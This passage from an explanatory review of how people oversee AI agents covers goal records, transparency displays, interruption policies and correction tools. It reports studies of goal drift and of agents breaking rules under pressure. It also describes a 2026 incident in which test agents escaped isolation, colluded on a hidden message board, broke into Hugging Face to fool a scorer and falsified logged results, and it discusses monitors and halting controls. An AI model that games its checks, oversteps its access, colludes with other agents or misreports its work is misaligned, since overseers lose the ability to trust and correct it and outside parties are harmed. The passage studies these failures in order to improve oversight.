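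In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied whether a user's wishes still affect an agent's work after the user withdraws them. They turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user revises the request. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated information. All eight models they compared also did worse overall when the user arrived at the final task through revisions than when the user gave it in a single message.

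The researchers then had the system write down, before answering, the requirements that still applied. On one set of tests, this raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. This suggests that part of the problem is poor record-keeping, which is easier to fix than a failure to understand people.

### An explicit record of goals

*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, November 2026), by four Microsoft researchers, proposes making such a record permanent. It argues that an office worker's goals should be stored in a structure that both the worker and their AI systems can read and revise.

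Each goal in the structure has answers to up to seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. The answer to "why" links a goal to the broader goals it serves, and the answer to "how" links it to its sub-goals. The record also shows whether the goal is active, finished or abandoned, how it has changed, and whether the user stated it or the system inferred it.

In the search at sea, such a record could help the agent notice when a sighting elsewhere had made searching sector A pointless. If the agent had inferred from the coordinator's orders that the eastern edge no longer mattered, the record would mark this as a guess, and the coordinator could reject it before the agent acted on it.

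Molinaro and colleagues want people to endorse the goals that guide their agents, partly because inferring those goals is unreliable on its own. An agent's evidence is mostly what someone has already done, while a goal concerns what they want to happen next. But people don't always know their own goals either, and may recognise an important one only when somebody suggests it. The researchers therefore favour having the system propose goals and the user correct them.

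The proposal has not been tested experimentally, and the paper acknowledges its weaknesses. Even an accurate record can quickly go out of date, but asking users to approve every change would burden them. An employer could use a detailed record of someone's goals to monitor them. An agent can also have the right goal on record and still act against it, so the paper describes the layer as "infrastructure for alignment rather than a solution to alignment itself."

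## Whether users can follow and redirect an agent at an acceptable cost

Even an agent with a good record of its user's goals will sometimes choose the wrong sub-goal, and someone has to notice when it does. Suppose an agent saves its user an hour of work, but the user spends 40 minutes watching and correcting it. The user saves 20 minutes, and any mistakes they missed reduce that benefit. An agent that chooses its own sub-goals needs more watching, because the user has to check what it decided to do as well as how well it did it.

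### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who hand work over to a machine tend to lose track of it and then struggle to take over when it fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* explains that automation turns people from active controllers into passive supervisors of systems that very rarely fail but need critical help when they do. People find it hard to stay alert for such rare failures. They also take in less when they watch work than when they do it, and their own skills fade.

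In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir describe the "automation conundrum", in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as a system becomes more reliable.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people oversee a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants used the agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail. In the other two, the code broke a requirement but still passed the checks. Participants could find these silent faults only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or running their own tests. The instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

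Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with recorded results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. People caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop would fit what one regular AI user said in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

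The experiment also gives an idea of how much time good oversight takes. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairs, but an agent may seem much slower once the time spent checking its work is counted.

A badly chosen sub-goal could be harder to catch than a fault in code, because an agent can pursue the wrong thing competently without anything looking broken. For example, the drift simulation could run perfectly while slowing the program that looks for people in the sea.

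### What an agent should show

One remedy is to show users more of what the agent is doing and why. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's model of agent transparency, which Barnes, Chen and Hill describe in *Humans and Autonomy* (2017), sorts this information into three levels, based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. For the relay at sea, the agent might show:

1. **Goals and actions:** "Drone 3 is leaving the search line to relay signals."
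2. **Reasoning:** "The radio link is weakening, and no ship is near enough to help."
3. **Projections:** "The link should now hold until dusk, but searching sector A will take 20 minutes longer."

A coordinator who had heard about the approaching ship would spot the agent's mistake from the second level. The first level shows only that a drone is leaving, and the third makes the relay look like a good tradeoff.

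Researchers tested the model on a simplified version of IMPACT, the control station for defending a base. In each of 24 scenarios, the agent offered two plans and recommended one. Further information supported the recommended plan in 63% of the scenarios and the other plan in the rest. Participants made better choices as they saw more levels. They accepted fewer bad recommendations and rejected fewer good ones when the screen showed the agent's reasoning. They trusted the agent more when they could see its projections as well, and the extra information didn't increase their workload or slow them down.

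Showing uncertainty has had mixed results. In a second experiment with the same kind of task, it improved participants' choices, especially when they needed to reject the agent's recommendation, but it didn't raise their trust. In studies of a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad, it brought no clear benefit. In simulated convoy missions, short explanations helped people avoid relying on the agent too much, but unnecessary detail worsened their performance.

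Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, about half of them military. They found a promising trend towards better situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. The effects varied with the task and how designers fitted the information into the display.

This is fairly good evidence that transparency helps people judge an agent's choices once they are paying attention, but weaker evidence that it solves the out-of-the-loop problem. In the experiment with two plans, participants had to make a decision in every scenario, which gave them a reason to read the explanation, whereas a coordinator who is watching the sea may never open it.

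### Displays of goals and progress

A user who only glances at an agent occasionally also needs to see how its current step fits into the whole mission. Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Team Cognition*, propose a display for this called Goal Terrain. It lays out a plan as goals and sub-goals, with their priorities, the resources each one uses and the goals that depend on it. During the work, it marks where events differ from the plan, then updates the chance of achieving each goal.

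In their example, a soldier, two ground robots and a drone search a road for a suspicious package before a convoy arrives. The road must be clear before the convoy can pass, and the soldier has to keep a safe distance from the package. The drone can watch for enemy fighters or look for a remote detonator, but it can't do both. If the team finds several packages instead of one, the display shows how this affects the convoy. It also offers alternatives, such as bringing in more help or diverting the convoy, and compares them by their likely outcomes.

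The same display would suit the relay, because the coordinator could see the gain in radio contact next to the loss in search coverage. The projections would still be wrong if nobody had told the system about the ship. Goal Terrain was only a concept with a rough drawing in 2023, and Carraway and colleagues left it to future work to test whether the display helps teams replan.

### When to interrupt the user

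Displays help only when someone looks at them, so an agent also needs a way to decide when to alert the user. In the early 2000s, SRI, the institute behind the office assistants described earlier, developed a method for commanders who had to follow hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) treats information as valuable if it helps the user make a decision, but an alert as valuable only if that benefit outweighs the disruption to the user.

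Whether information is worth sending depends on the commander's situation as well as on whether the information is new. News that a vehicle is late may be useful but not worth an alert while the commander is dealing with an attack. An old fact may be worth repeating if the commander needs it for the next decision and seems to have forgotten it.

SRI's program didn't calculate these values as exact numbers, because the designers thought that nobody could supply realistic figures for every outcome. It used rules that a commander could adjust:

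1. **Is the change large enough to matter?** By default, a unit had to be 30 seconds late or 150 metres out of position. A plan that needed tight coordination could lower the first limit to, say, 10 seconds.
2. **Does the commander already know?** After an alert about a friendly unit, the program held back similar alerts about that unit for 120 seconds. For enemy forces, the interval was 90 seconds. After 12 minutes, it no longer assumed that the commander remembered an earlier alert.
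3. **How urgent is it?** The program gave each alert one of four priorities. The highest was generally for threats to life.

The designers tested the program on a simulated operation with 90 minutes of detailed action. The program received more than 45,000 events in that time and gave the battalion's commander 73 alerts. SRI and its military experts judged that it had caught every important situation and that less than 10% of its alerts were not worth issuing. For comparison, they cite a children's intensive care unit where 86% of alarms were false.

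This is a large reduction, but the 10% figure comes from the designers and their advisers, who reviewed the alerts from one scenario. No commander had to answer the alerts while fighting a battle. Even if almost every alert was justified, 73 in 90 minutes is one every 74 seconds, which would leave little time for anything else.

The method also needs a plan to compare events with. If an agent rewrites the plan whenever it changes its sub-goal, a drone that leaves the search line no longer counts as out of position. To catch this, the program would have to treat a change of plan as an event that may require an alert.

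### Acting, asking or staying silent

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave a more exact rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Under this rule, an agent estimates the probability that the user wants something done, then compares the expected values of doing it, asking first and staying silent. One of the assistants he worked on read a user's emails and could offer to put a meeting in the calendar.

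We can apply this to the relay with invented values, where 1 is the best result and 0 the worst:

| What the agent does | If the coordinator wants the relay | If the coordinator doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the drone | 1 | 0 |
| Asks first | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Stays silent | 0 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the coordinator wants the relay, the expected value is p for moving the drone, 1 − p for staying silent, and 0.8p + 0.9(1 − p) for asking. The agent should therefore stay silent when p is below 0.11, ask when p is between 0.11 and 0.82, and move the drone when p is above 0.82. The earlier calculation of whether to ask about the ship works the same way.

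Suppose the coordinator is busy, which lowers both values for asking by 0.3. The agent should then ask only when p is between 0.44 and 0.55. If p is 0.6, the agent moves the drone without asking, though it would have asked a coordinator who had time. The agent interrupts a busy user less often partly because the rule lets it act on weaker evidence.

The remedy is to account for the harm of a wrong action. If moving the drone against the coordinator's wishes is worth −1 instead of 0, the agent should keep asking until p reaches 0.76, even when the coordinator is busy. How well the rule works depends on these values, and users who haven't thought about them leave the choice to the designer.

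Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus* proposes a similar calculation for coding agents. The agent can notify the user, ask a question, prepare a draft for later or stay silent, depending on the user's state and the expected benefit of interrupting. The essay gives no test results.

Even a justified alert may not change what the user does. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When the developers received explicit warnings, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

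### Correcting an agent's goals or plan

A user who notices a problem still has to correct it, ideally without losing the agent's good work. Accepting direction was one of ten challenges that researchers set for automation in 2004, and agents built on language models still fail at it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 42 incidents in which users could not successfully intervene. In 25 of them, the agent received the user's objection but carried on or escalated. In the other 17, users tried to stop or interrupt a more autonomous agent but could not regain control. Because these incidents are all failures, they don't show how often redirection works.

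One approach lets users correct the agent's goals and leaves the steps to the software. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a system in which one agent divides a request among several others. The system separates goals, the results a user wants, from tasks, the ways to reach them. "Have a confirmed ticket to San Francisco for under $400" is a goal, while searching for flights and applying a coupon are tasks.

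In OrchVis, the user edits and confirms the goals before work starts. The system then turns each goal into conditions that software can check, and shows progress by goal. It hides the tasks unless the user wants to see them. If two goals conflict, such as a flight and an evening show, it pauses only the affected work and suggests fixes.

This could greatly reduce how much users have to monitor the agent, but it assumes that the conditions cover everything the user cares about. An agent could meet the price limit by booking a flight with two overnight stops, and the goal would still appear complete.

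OrchVis scores each goal by adding the share of hard constraints the agent has met to a weighted share of the soft ones. If the weight is 1, a result that breaks half the hard constraints but meets every soft one scores 1.5, while a result that meets every hard constraint and no soft ones scores only 1. OrchVis separately reports whether the agent achieved the goal, and users should look at that first. Zhou's paper presents a design without any participants or results, so we don't know whether people would supervise better this way.

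The alternative is to let users correct the plan itself. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for agents that operate ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Plover displays the agent's plan as a list of steps. The user can edit a step, type an instruction or draw on a picture of the screen to show where the agent should click. Plover then proposes a revised plan for the user to approve. The revision can change only the remaining steps, so the record of finished work stays intact. Plover also proposes a repair without being asked if the agent keeps repeating actions and the screen hardly changes.

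Plover failed or only partly succeeded on 26 of 38 difficult tasks when it worked without help. When it tried those 26 again with a person making corrections, its results improved on 23, including 17 complete successes. There were about two corrections per task, and each took less than 30 seconds.

Supervision takes longer than these excellent figures suggest, because they leave out the time spent watching for something to correct. The paper's first author, who knew the system thoroughly, made the corrections, so Venkatesan and colleagues present the result as an upper bound. Without a second unaided run for comparison, we also can't tell how many of the tasks would have gone better without the corrections.

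Plover worked best when a mistake, such as a click on the wrong menu, affected only one part of the task. Two of the three tasks that still failed began with a bad plan, and the errors spread through later steps until small repairs could no longer fix them. Users therefore have good reason to read the plan before the agent starts, since it may be too late to step in once something has visibly gone wrong.

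But reading a plan may also reassure people too easily. Venkatesan and colleagues warn that users may accept progress too readily when a system with a visible plan appears confident, but they raise this as an open question and did not test it.

In another part of their study, Plover planned 25 tasks unaided. Its plans scored 0.97 out of 1 for having steps that the agent could carry out, but only 0.62 for covering the phases of a reference solution and 0.41 for matching their order. A different order isn't always wrong, but a plan can consist almost entirely of sensible-looking steps and still miss part of the work. People who trusted a coding agent because its code passed the checks made a mistake similar to trusting such a plan because its steps look sensible. Venkatesan and colleagues suggest a display that marks doubtful steps, which would at least show users where to look.

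### One user and many agents

Users increasingly supervise several agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers, who estimated that they spent about 45% of their coding time running agents in parallel, usually three at a time. They started doing this to fill the time spent waiting for a single agent. Many failed to notice when agents had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which agent was doing what. One developer who ran five or six agents said that constantly answering their questions and redirecting them came to feel like full-time coding again.

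Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, which adds a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard that shows which agent needs attention. Sixteen developers each worked on one small software project with the tool and another without it. Each project had six tasks:

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
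| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |

The developers completed tasks 63% faster and reported that keeping track of their agents took less effort, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A dashboard can show that an agent is waiting or has finished, but the user needs to know much more to judge whether its work is right.

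The experiment also left out some of the most demanding supervision, since participants didn't have to review the agents' code or merge it into the rest of the project. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, even one agent can write several times faster than its user can read, so a user with three agents has to leave most of their code unread or let it wait.

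The longer a person spends checking each agent, the fewer agents they can manage. Barnes and colleagues discuss two measures: how long an agent can work without attention, and how long each contact with it takes. If every agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can in theory keep five going, because each 15-minute cycle has room for five contacts. If careful checking takes 6 minutes instead, the cycle lasts 18 minutes and has room for only three. Barnes and colleagues warn that such estimates depend on a predictable schedule, which combat rarely allows. Two agents may need help at the same time, and one will then have to wait or act alone.

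Another agent can take over some of the supervision. In the Army Research Laboratory's RoboLeader studies, an agent supervises several vehicles and suggests changes to the plan, while the human operator supervises that agent. OrchVis uses a similar arrangement. The user has far less to follow, but depends on the supervising agent to pass on what matters. A coordinator who receives only the message "search on schedule" wouldn't learn that one of the drones had left to relay signals.

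## When sub-goals lead to harmful activity, and what prevents it

An agent can do harm even when each of its sub-goals began as a sensible step. There are four main routes, and all of them could occur in the search at sea:

- **The sub-goal outlives its purpose.** A drone goes on relaying signals after a ship with a powerful radio has arrived.
- **It interferes with other work.** The drift simulation slows the analysis of the drones' pictures.
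- **The agent pursues it by forbidden means.** To get a drone home on a low battery, the agent flies it straight through the helicopter's route.
- **It replaces the goal it served.** The agent tries to keep the radio links strong so that the pictures reach the shore. It ends up holding all four drones near the coast, where the signal is excellent and there is nobody to find.

Interference can spread well beyond the agent that started it. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, separates each agent's local goals from the goal of the whole team. In one of its examples, each drone in a swarm maps part of a large area, and if one drops out, the others take over its part. But when agents depend on each other like this, one agent's error or deviation can escalate. At sea, the three remaining drones might widen their paths to cover for the relay,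 use up their batteries sooner and all have to return early. An agent that counted only the loss of one drone would badly underestimate the damage.

### Experiments on goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure, over a long task, from the goal its user gave it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report* using a simulated investment firm. A language model managed the firm's shares, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They set up the market so that the model could not do both.

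In one experiment, the agent worked through 30 simulated quarters while news articles and emails pushed it towards the other goal. For example, an agent with the emissions goal might read that rival firms were earning more, or hear from a pension fund that needed better returns. None of the messages told the agent to change its goal.

The drift score measures how much the pressure reduces the share of available money that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

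When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, all four models drifted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. With the emissions goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell significantly in every case when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

A high score could mean that an agent has lost track of its goal, or that it is trying to follow what look like changed priorities. An email from the firm's own investors might be a good reason to reconsider a briefly stated goal, and a human manager would probably at least ask someone about it.

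Another experiment dealt more directly with sub-goals. The agent's lasting goal was to reduce emissions, but its instructions told it to maximise profits first, as a step towards that goal. Once the firm reached a target, such as a certain value of assets, the agent had to notice for itself and switch to reducing emissions. The instructions also told it to sell its high-emission shares at that point.

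Models drifted more the longer the temporary phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money correctly, even after 64 quarters, and at worst kept a few shares it should have sold. Claude 3.5 Haiku also bought almost only the right shares, but kept more of the wrong ones as the phase grew longer.

The agents were generally worse at undoing what they had done for the temporary goal than at starting on the lasting one. The effects of a sub-goal can therefore remain after it is no longer needed, without the agent taking any new action that looks wrong. A user who reviewed only the latest trades would miss this. Similarly, a coordinator who checked only new orders would miss a relay drone that nobody had called back.

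For some models, the temporary goal seems to have replaced the lasting one altogether. The researchers combined the temporary phase with outside pressure and asked each agent at the end what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer never departed from its instructions, but GPT-4o mini's did in a large majority of runs.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most drift scores were much lower, so the length of the record was not the main cause. They also filled the record with examples of the agent replying in random strings, and drift rose with the number of examples. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern they find in their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

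### Drift that one agent passes to another

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with models from 2025 and more explicit instructions. These models resisted the pressure almost perfectly for 30 quarters.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini run the firm until it had drifted, and let a newer model take over with the full record of its work. They scored drift at each moment as

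0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) ÷ total money

Once the agent has invested all its money, this measure equals the fraction held in the wrong stocks, so an agent can bring it back to zero by correcting its predecessor's choices.

In a separate test, the researchers switched a model's own instructions from the profit goal to the emissions goal partway through, and kept the record of its earlier work. This resembles a user changing priorities mid-mission.

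| Model | After taking over from a drifting agent | After its instructions changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the assigned goal | Switched |
| GPT-5 mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched |
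| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without | Continued the drift | Switched |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept to the old goal |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning also kept to the old goal after its instructions changed.

When the models took over after a long temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters. The others put new money into the right shares but did not sell the old ones, much like the 2024 models. This matters to users because agents often take over from one another on long tasks. An agent that starts a night shift at sea by reading the day agent's log could inherit its mistakes, even if it would have made none of its own.

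Menon and colleagues found less inherited drift in a simulated emergency room, where Qwen3-235B was the only model that still deviated noticeably from its goal after taking over from an agent under pressure. They think this is mainly because sorting a queue of patients is simpler than managing investments. The agent's assigned goal was to see insured patients first, and the pressure was to see the sickest first. Many people would prefer the agent that drifted, but drift scores measure only how closely an agent keeps to its assigned goal, not whether that goal is a good one.

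### Rules that agents break for a good cause

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found a similar problem with rules. They gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code favoured the opposite. In one case, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check, while the comments called for repeating the check for security.

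GPT-5 mini was breaking that rule in every run by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. When the rule instead protected security and the comments argued for speed, GPT-5 mini mostly obeyed.

The results were similar for privacy. GPT-5 mini never broke a rule to export full user records until comments objected to the rule, and then it broke it almost constantly. Haiku also drifted towards privacy. Grok drifted the other way. When told to make the records anonymous, it exported them in full after comments argued that full records would be more useful.

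If an agent will break a rule to protect people's data, anyone who can write a comment in the code can steer it by inventing a security problem. Some users would still be grateful to such an agent, and it may seem to have good judgement. The test used small programs and rather artificial rules. It covered only values related to safety, so it doesn't measure how readily agents drop rules about, say, code style.

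### Conflicts that nobody foresaw

Sometimes an agent can't satisfy all its goals and limits, and nobody has told it which to prioritize. In their AAAI paper *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) work out what an agent would need to know to handle such conflicts as people would expect.

Jones and colleagues first sort conflicts by cause. Two rules may contradict each other, or rest on values that have no common measure. Compatible rules may still be impossible to satisfy together because time, space or fuel is short, or because obeying one prevents the agent from obeying another. Other conflicts arise because the agent doesn't know enough about the situation. Designers can remove many contradictions in advance, so Jones and colleagues concentrate on conflicts that come from the situation itself.

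Their proposed agent would go through five steps:

1. Recognise that the conflict is new, before acting out of habit.
2. Work out what type of conflict it is.
3. Look for further information that might bear on it.
4. Compare possible courses of action and choose one.
5. Carry it out and check whether the conflict has gone away.

One of their simulations resembles the earlier conflict between the battery rule and the life raft. An uncrewed ship has urgent orders to return to port when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 nautical miles, but the sailor may be 15 miles back. The researchers first had the ship weigh the value of a rescue against the value of reaching port. Across 1,000 simulated searches, it made a reasonable tradeoff, but it sometimes spotted the sailor and then headed back to port.

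Most people would consider abandoning a sailor the ship has seen much worse than failing to find one. So Jones and colleagues tried a different policy, which lets the ship give up a search but requires it to complete a rescue once it has seen the sailor. This policy did almost as well overall. The drone's equivalent would be a battery rule that doesn't apply when people are in view. A coordinator who thought of that exception could write it in advance, but Jones and colleagues want the agent to recognise it from knowing how people regard rescue.

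In another simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the guard ship can reach only one in time. Ranking its duties doesn't help, because all four are the same duty. The best strategy combined the likely ransom for each ship with the chance of arriving in time, and it beat going to the nearest or most valuable ship. The researchers then added a memo from command saying that more merchant ships now carried water cannons. A guard ship that ignored the memo sometimes protected ships that could have defended themselves. The guard ship also has to judge the source of such information, since an anonymous post online would deserve less weight than a memo from command.

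Sometimes an agent can avoid choosing between two tasks. If the guard ship has to inspect a drifting object while pirates attack elsewhere, it can send a small drone to mark the object with a beacon, respond to the attack, and inspect the object later.

These examples illustrate the requirements but don't test whether current agents meet them. The researchers supplied the relevant knowledge and strategies themselves and didn't ask people what the ship should do. They found no existing method that covers all the requirements, though they consider goal reasoning a promising place to start.

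### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well agents exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

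METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

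Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked. Their sub-goals formed a chain:

1. Complete the assigned task.
2. If the task is impossible, get the scorer to pass it anyway.
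3. To fool the scorer, find out how it works.
4. To find that out, look for clues inside Hugging Face.

Each step served the one before it, but by the second step the agents had abandoned the shared objective. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, and a false pass would have made that measurement inaccurate. By the fourth step, the agents were also harming a company that had no part in the test.

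The attack was unnecessary even as a way to cheat. The agents assumed that the scorer would check whether they got their answers by the intended method. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, and the agents already had a way to cheat that would have worked.

The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway because they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly took part. Some agents put the shared project ahead of the tasks it was supposed to serve, risking failure on those tasks to gather information for the group.

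Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An internal OpenAI model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5%.

Almost all the investigation's evidence dates from 7 to 13 July, although agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. Still, the investigators had over a thousand transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which is unusually direct evidence of how a chain of sub-goals went wrong.

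### What preventive measures can and cannot stop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's safeguards into three stages. During research, the company keeps models in closed environments. When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. Most of these safeguards are versions of long-established security measures, and none blocks every route to harm.

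**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its task requires. This is a good defence against forbidden means, as is a ban on payments in the conference agent's settings. But an agent can still misuse the access it needs. For example, an agent that needs to steer drones can steer one to the wrong place. In July, the permission agents needed to install software also let them communicate.

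**Isolation** cuts an agent off from other systems and other agents. It can protect outsiders even when nobody has noticed that a sub-goal has gone wrong. The July agents got around their isolation, so OpenAI moved the training and testing of its most advanced models into offline environments and had its strongest models look for ways out. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, they found several, including new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between separate tasks. This kind of testing can't prove that no gaps remain. Isolation is also impractical for much useful work. For example, an agent running the drone search has to be able to contact the drones.

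**Approval before irreversible acts** suits payments, deletions and anything else the user can't undo. It depends on the user's judgement, and developers have accepted sabotaged code even after explicit warnings. Approval also does little to stop an agent from pursuing a sub-goal that no longer serves its purpose, because the agent can continue without making a new request. Approval is even harder with large groups of agents. In July, the agents posted a message or file about every six seconds on average, far too fast for a person to approve each one.

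**Monitoring** can catch harmful behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced more monitoring of models' written reasoning. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The July agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, so this monitoring might well have exposed them.

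However, monitoring needs accurate records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR studied, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions. All the cases METR saw were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed larger ones. Monitoring also takes extra computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A monitor that looks for suspicious actions may also miss a sub-goal that has merely become pointless, unless it checks whether the reason for that sub-goal still holds.

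**Halting** limits how long harm can continue. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that covers every research job in which a model produces output. The system stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if the system itself fails. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

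Without an automatic trigger, the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. If staff spend the full 30 minutes on an alert, the agent could run for just over half an hour after the system flags it. Halting the agent doesn't reverse the damage, as the Nagoya crew found after switching off the autopilots. Stopping an agent that steers drones is unsafe unless its designers have given the drones a safe fallback, such as flying home.

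These descriptions of the new safeguards come from OpenAI, and METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to be as rigorous as the evidence-based safety cases in other safety-critical industries.

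### How much freedom the record supports

The drift experiments don't justify forbidding agents to choose their own sub-goals. Models from 2025 that were given explicit instructions resisted pressure that had diverted older models. The newer models failed mostly when a temporary goal ended, when they took over another agent's work, or when their instructions changed.

This suggests that an agent should record why it adopted a sub-goal, when the sub-goal ends and what it must then undo. For the relay, it might write, "Keep the link working until a ship with a radio reaches sector A, then return the drone to the search line." The experiments didn't test such records, but the models tended to keep shares they should have sold, which is a good reason to record what must be undone.

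The Hugging Face break-in is a more serious problem for the view that users can state an intent and leave the steps to the agent. That approach works only if the agent rejects steps that would defeat the purpose. The July agents went ahead after recognising that the attack was outside their task, so a clearer statement of what OpenAI wanted might not have stopped them. Stopping them would probably have required different training or a barrier they could not get past.

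The July agents worked under quite different conditions from ordinary agents. They had hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and OpenAI points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training. We therefore can't infer much from the incident about how often an office assistant will choose a harmful sub-goal. But METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log them systematically.

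Users should therefore decide how much freedom to give an agent based partly on how much damage it could do, even if its sub-goals are usually sensible. At sea, the agent can choose routes within sector A because the coordinator can correct a bad one. But a barrier in the drones' own software, which the agent can't change, has to keep them out of the helicopter's route.

It may also help to let an agent report failure. Many of the July agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks they could not complete. If four drones can't cover sector A before dark, the coordinator needs to know, but an agent that gets credit only for finishing the sector has a reason to falsely report that it finished.

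## Limiting an agent's use of computing

When an agent works on a sub-goal, it uses processing, model calls, time and money that could have gone to the user's current goal. At sea, the agent may know how long the drift simulation would occupy the shared computer and how much the simulation is likely to reveal, but the coordinator may be the only one who knows that a helicopter crew needs the drones' pictures in the next five minutes. Whether to run the simulation therefore depends partly on mission priorities.

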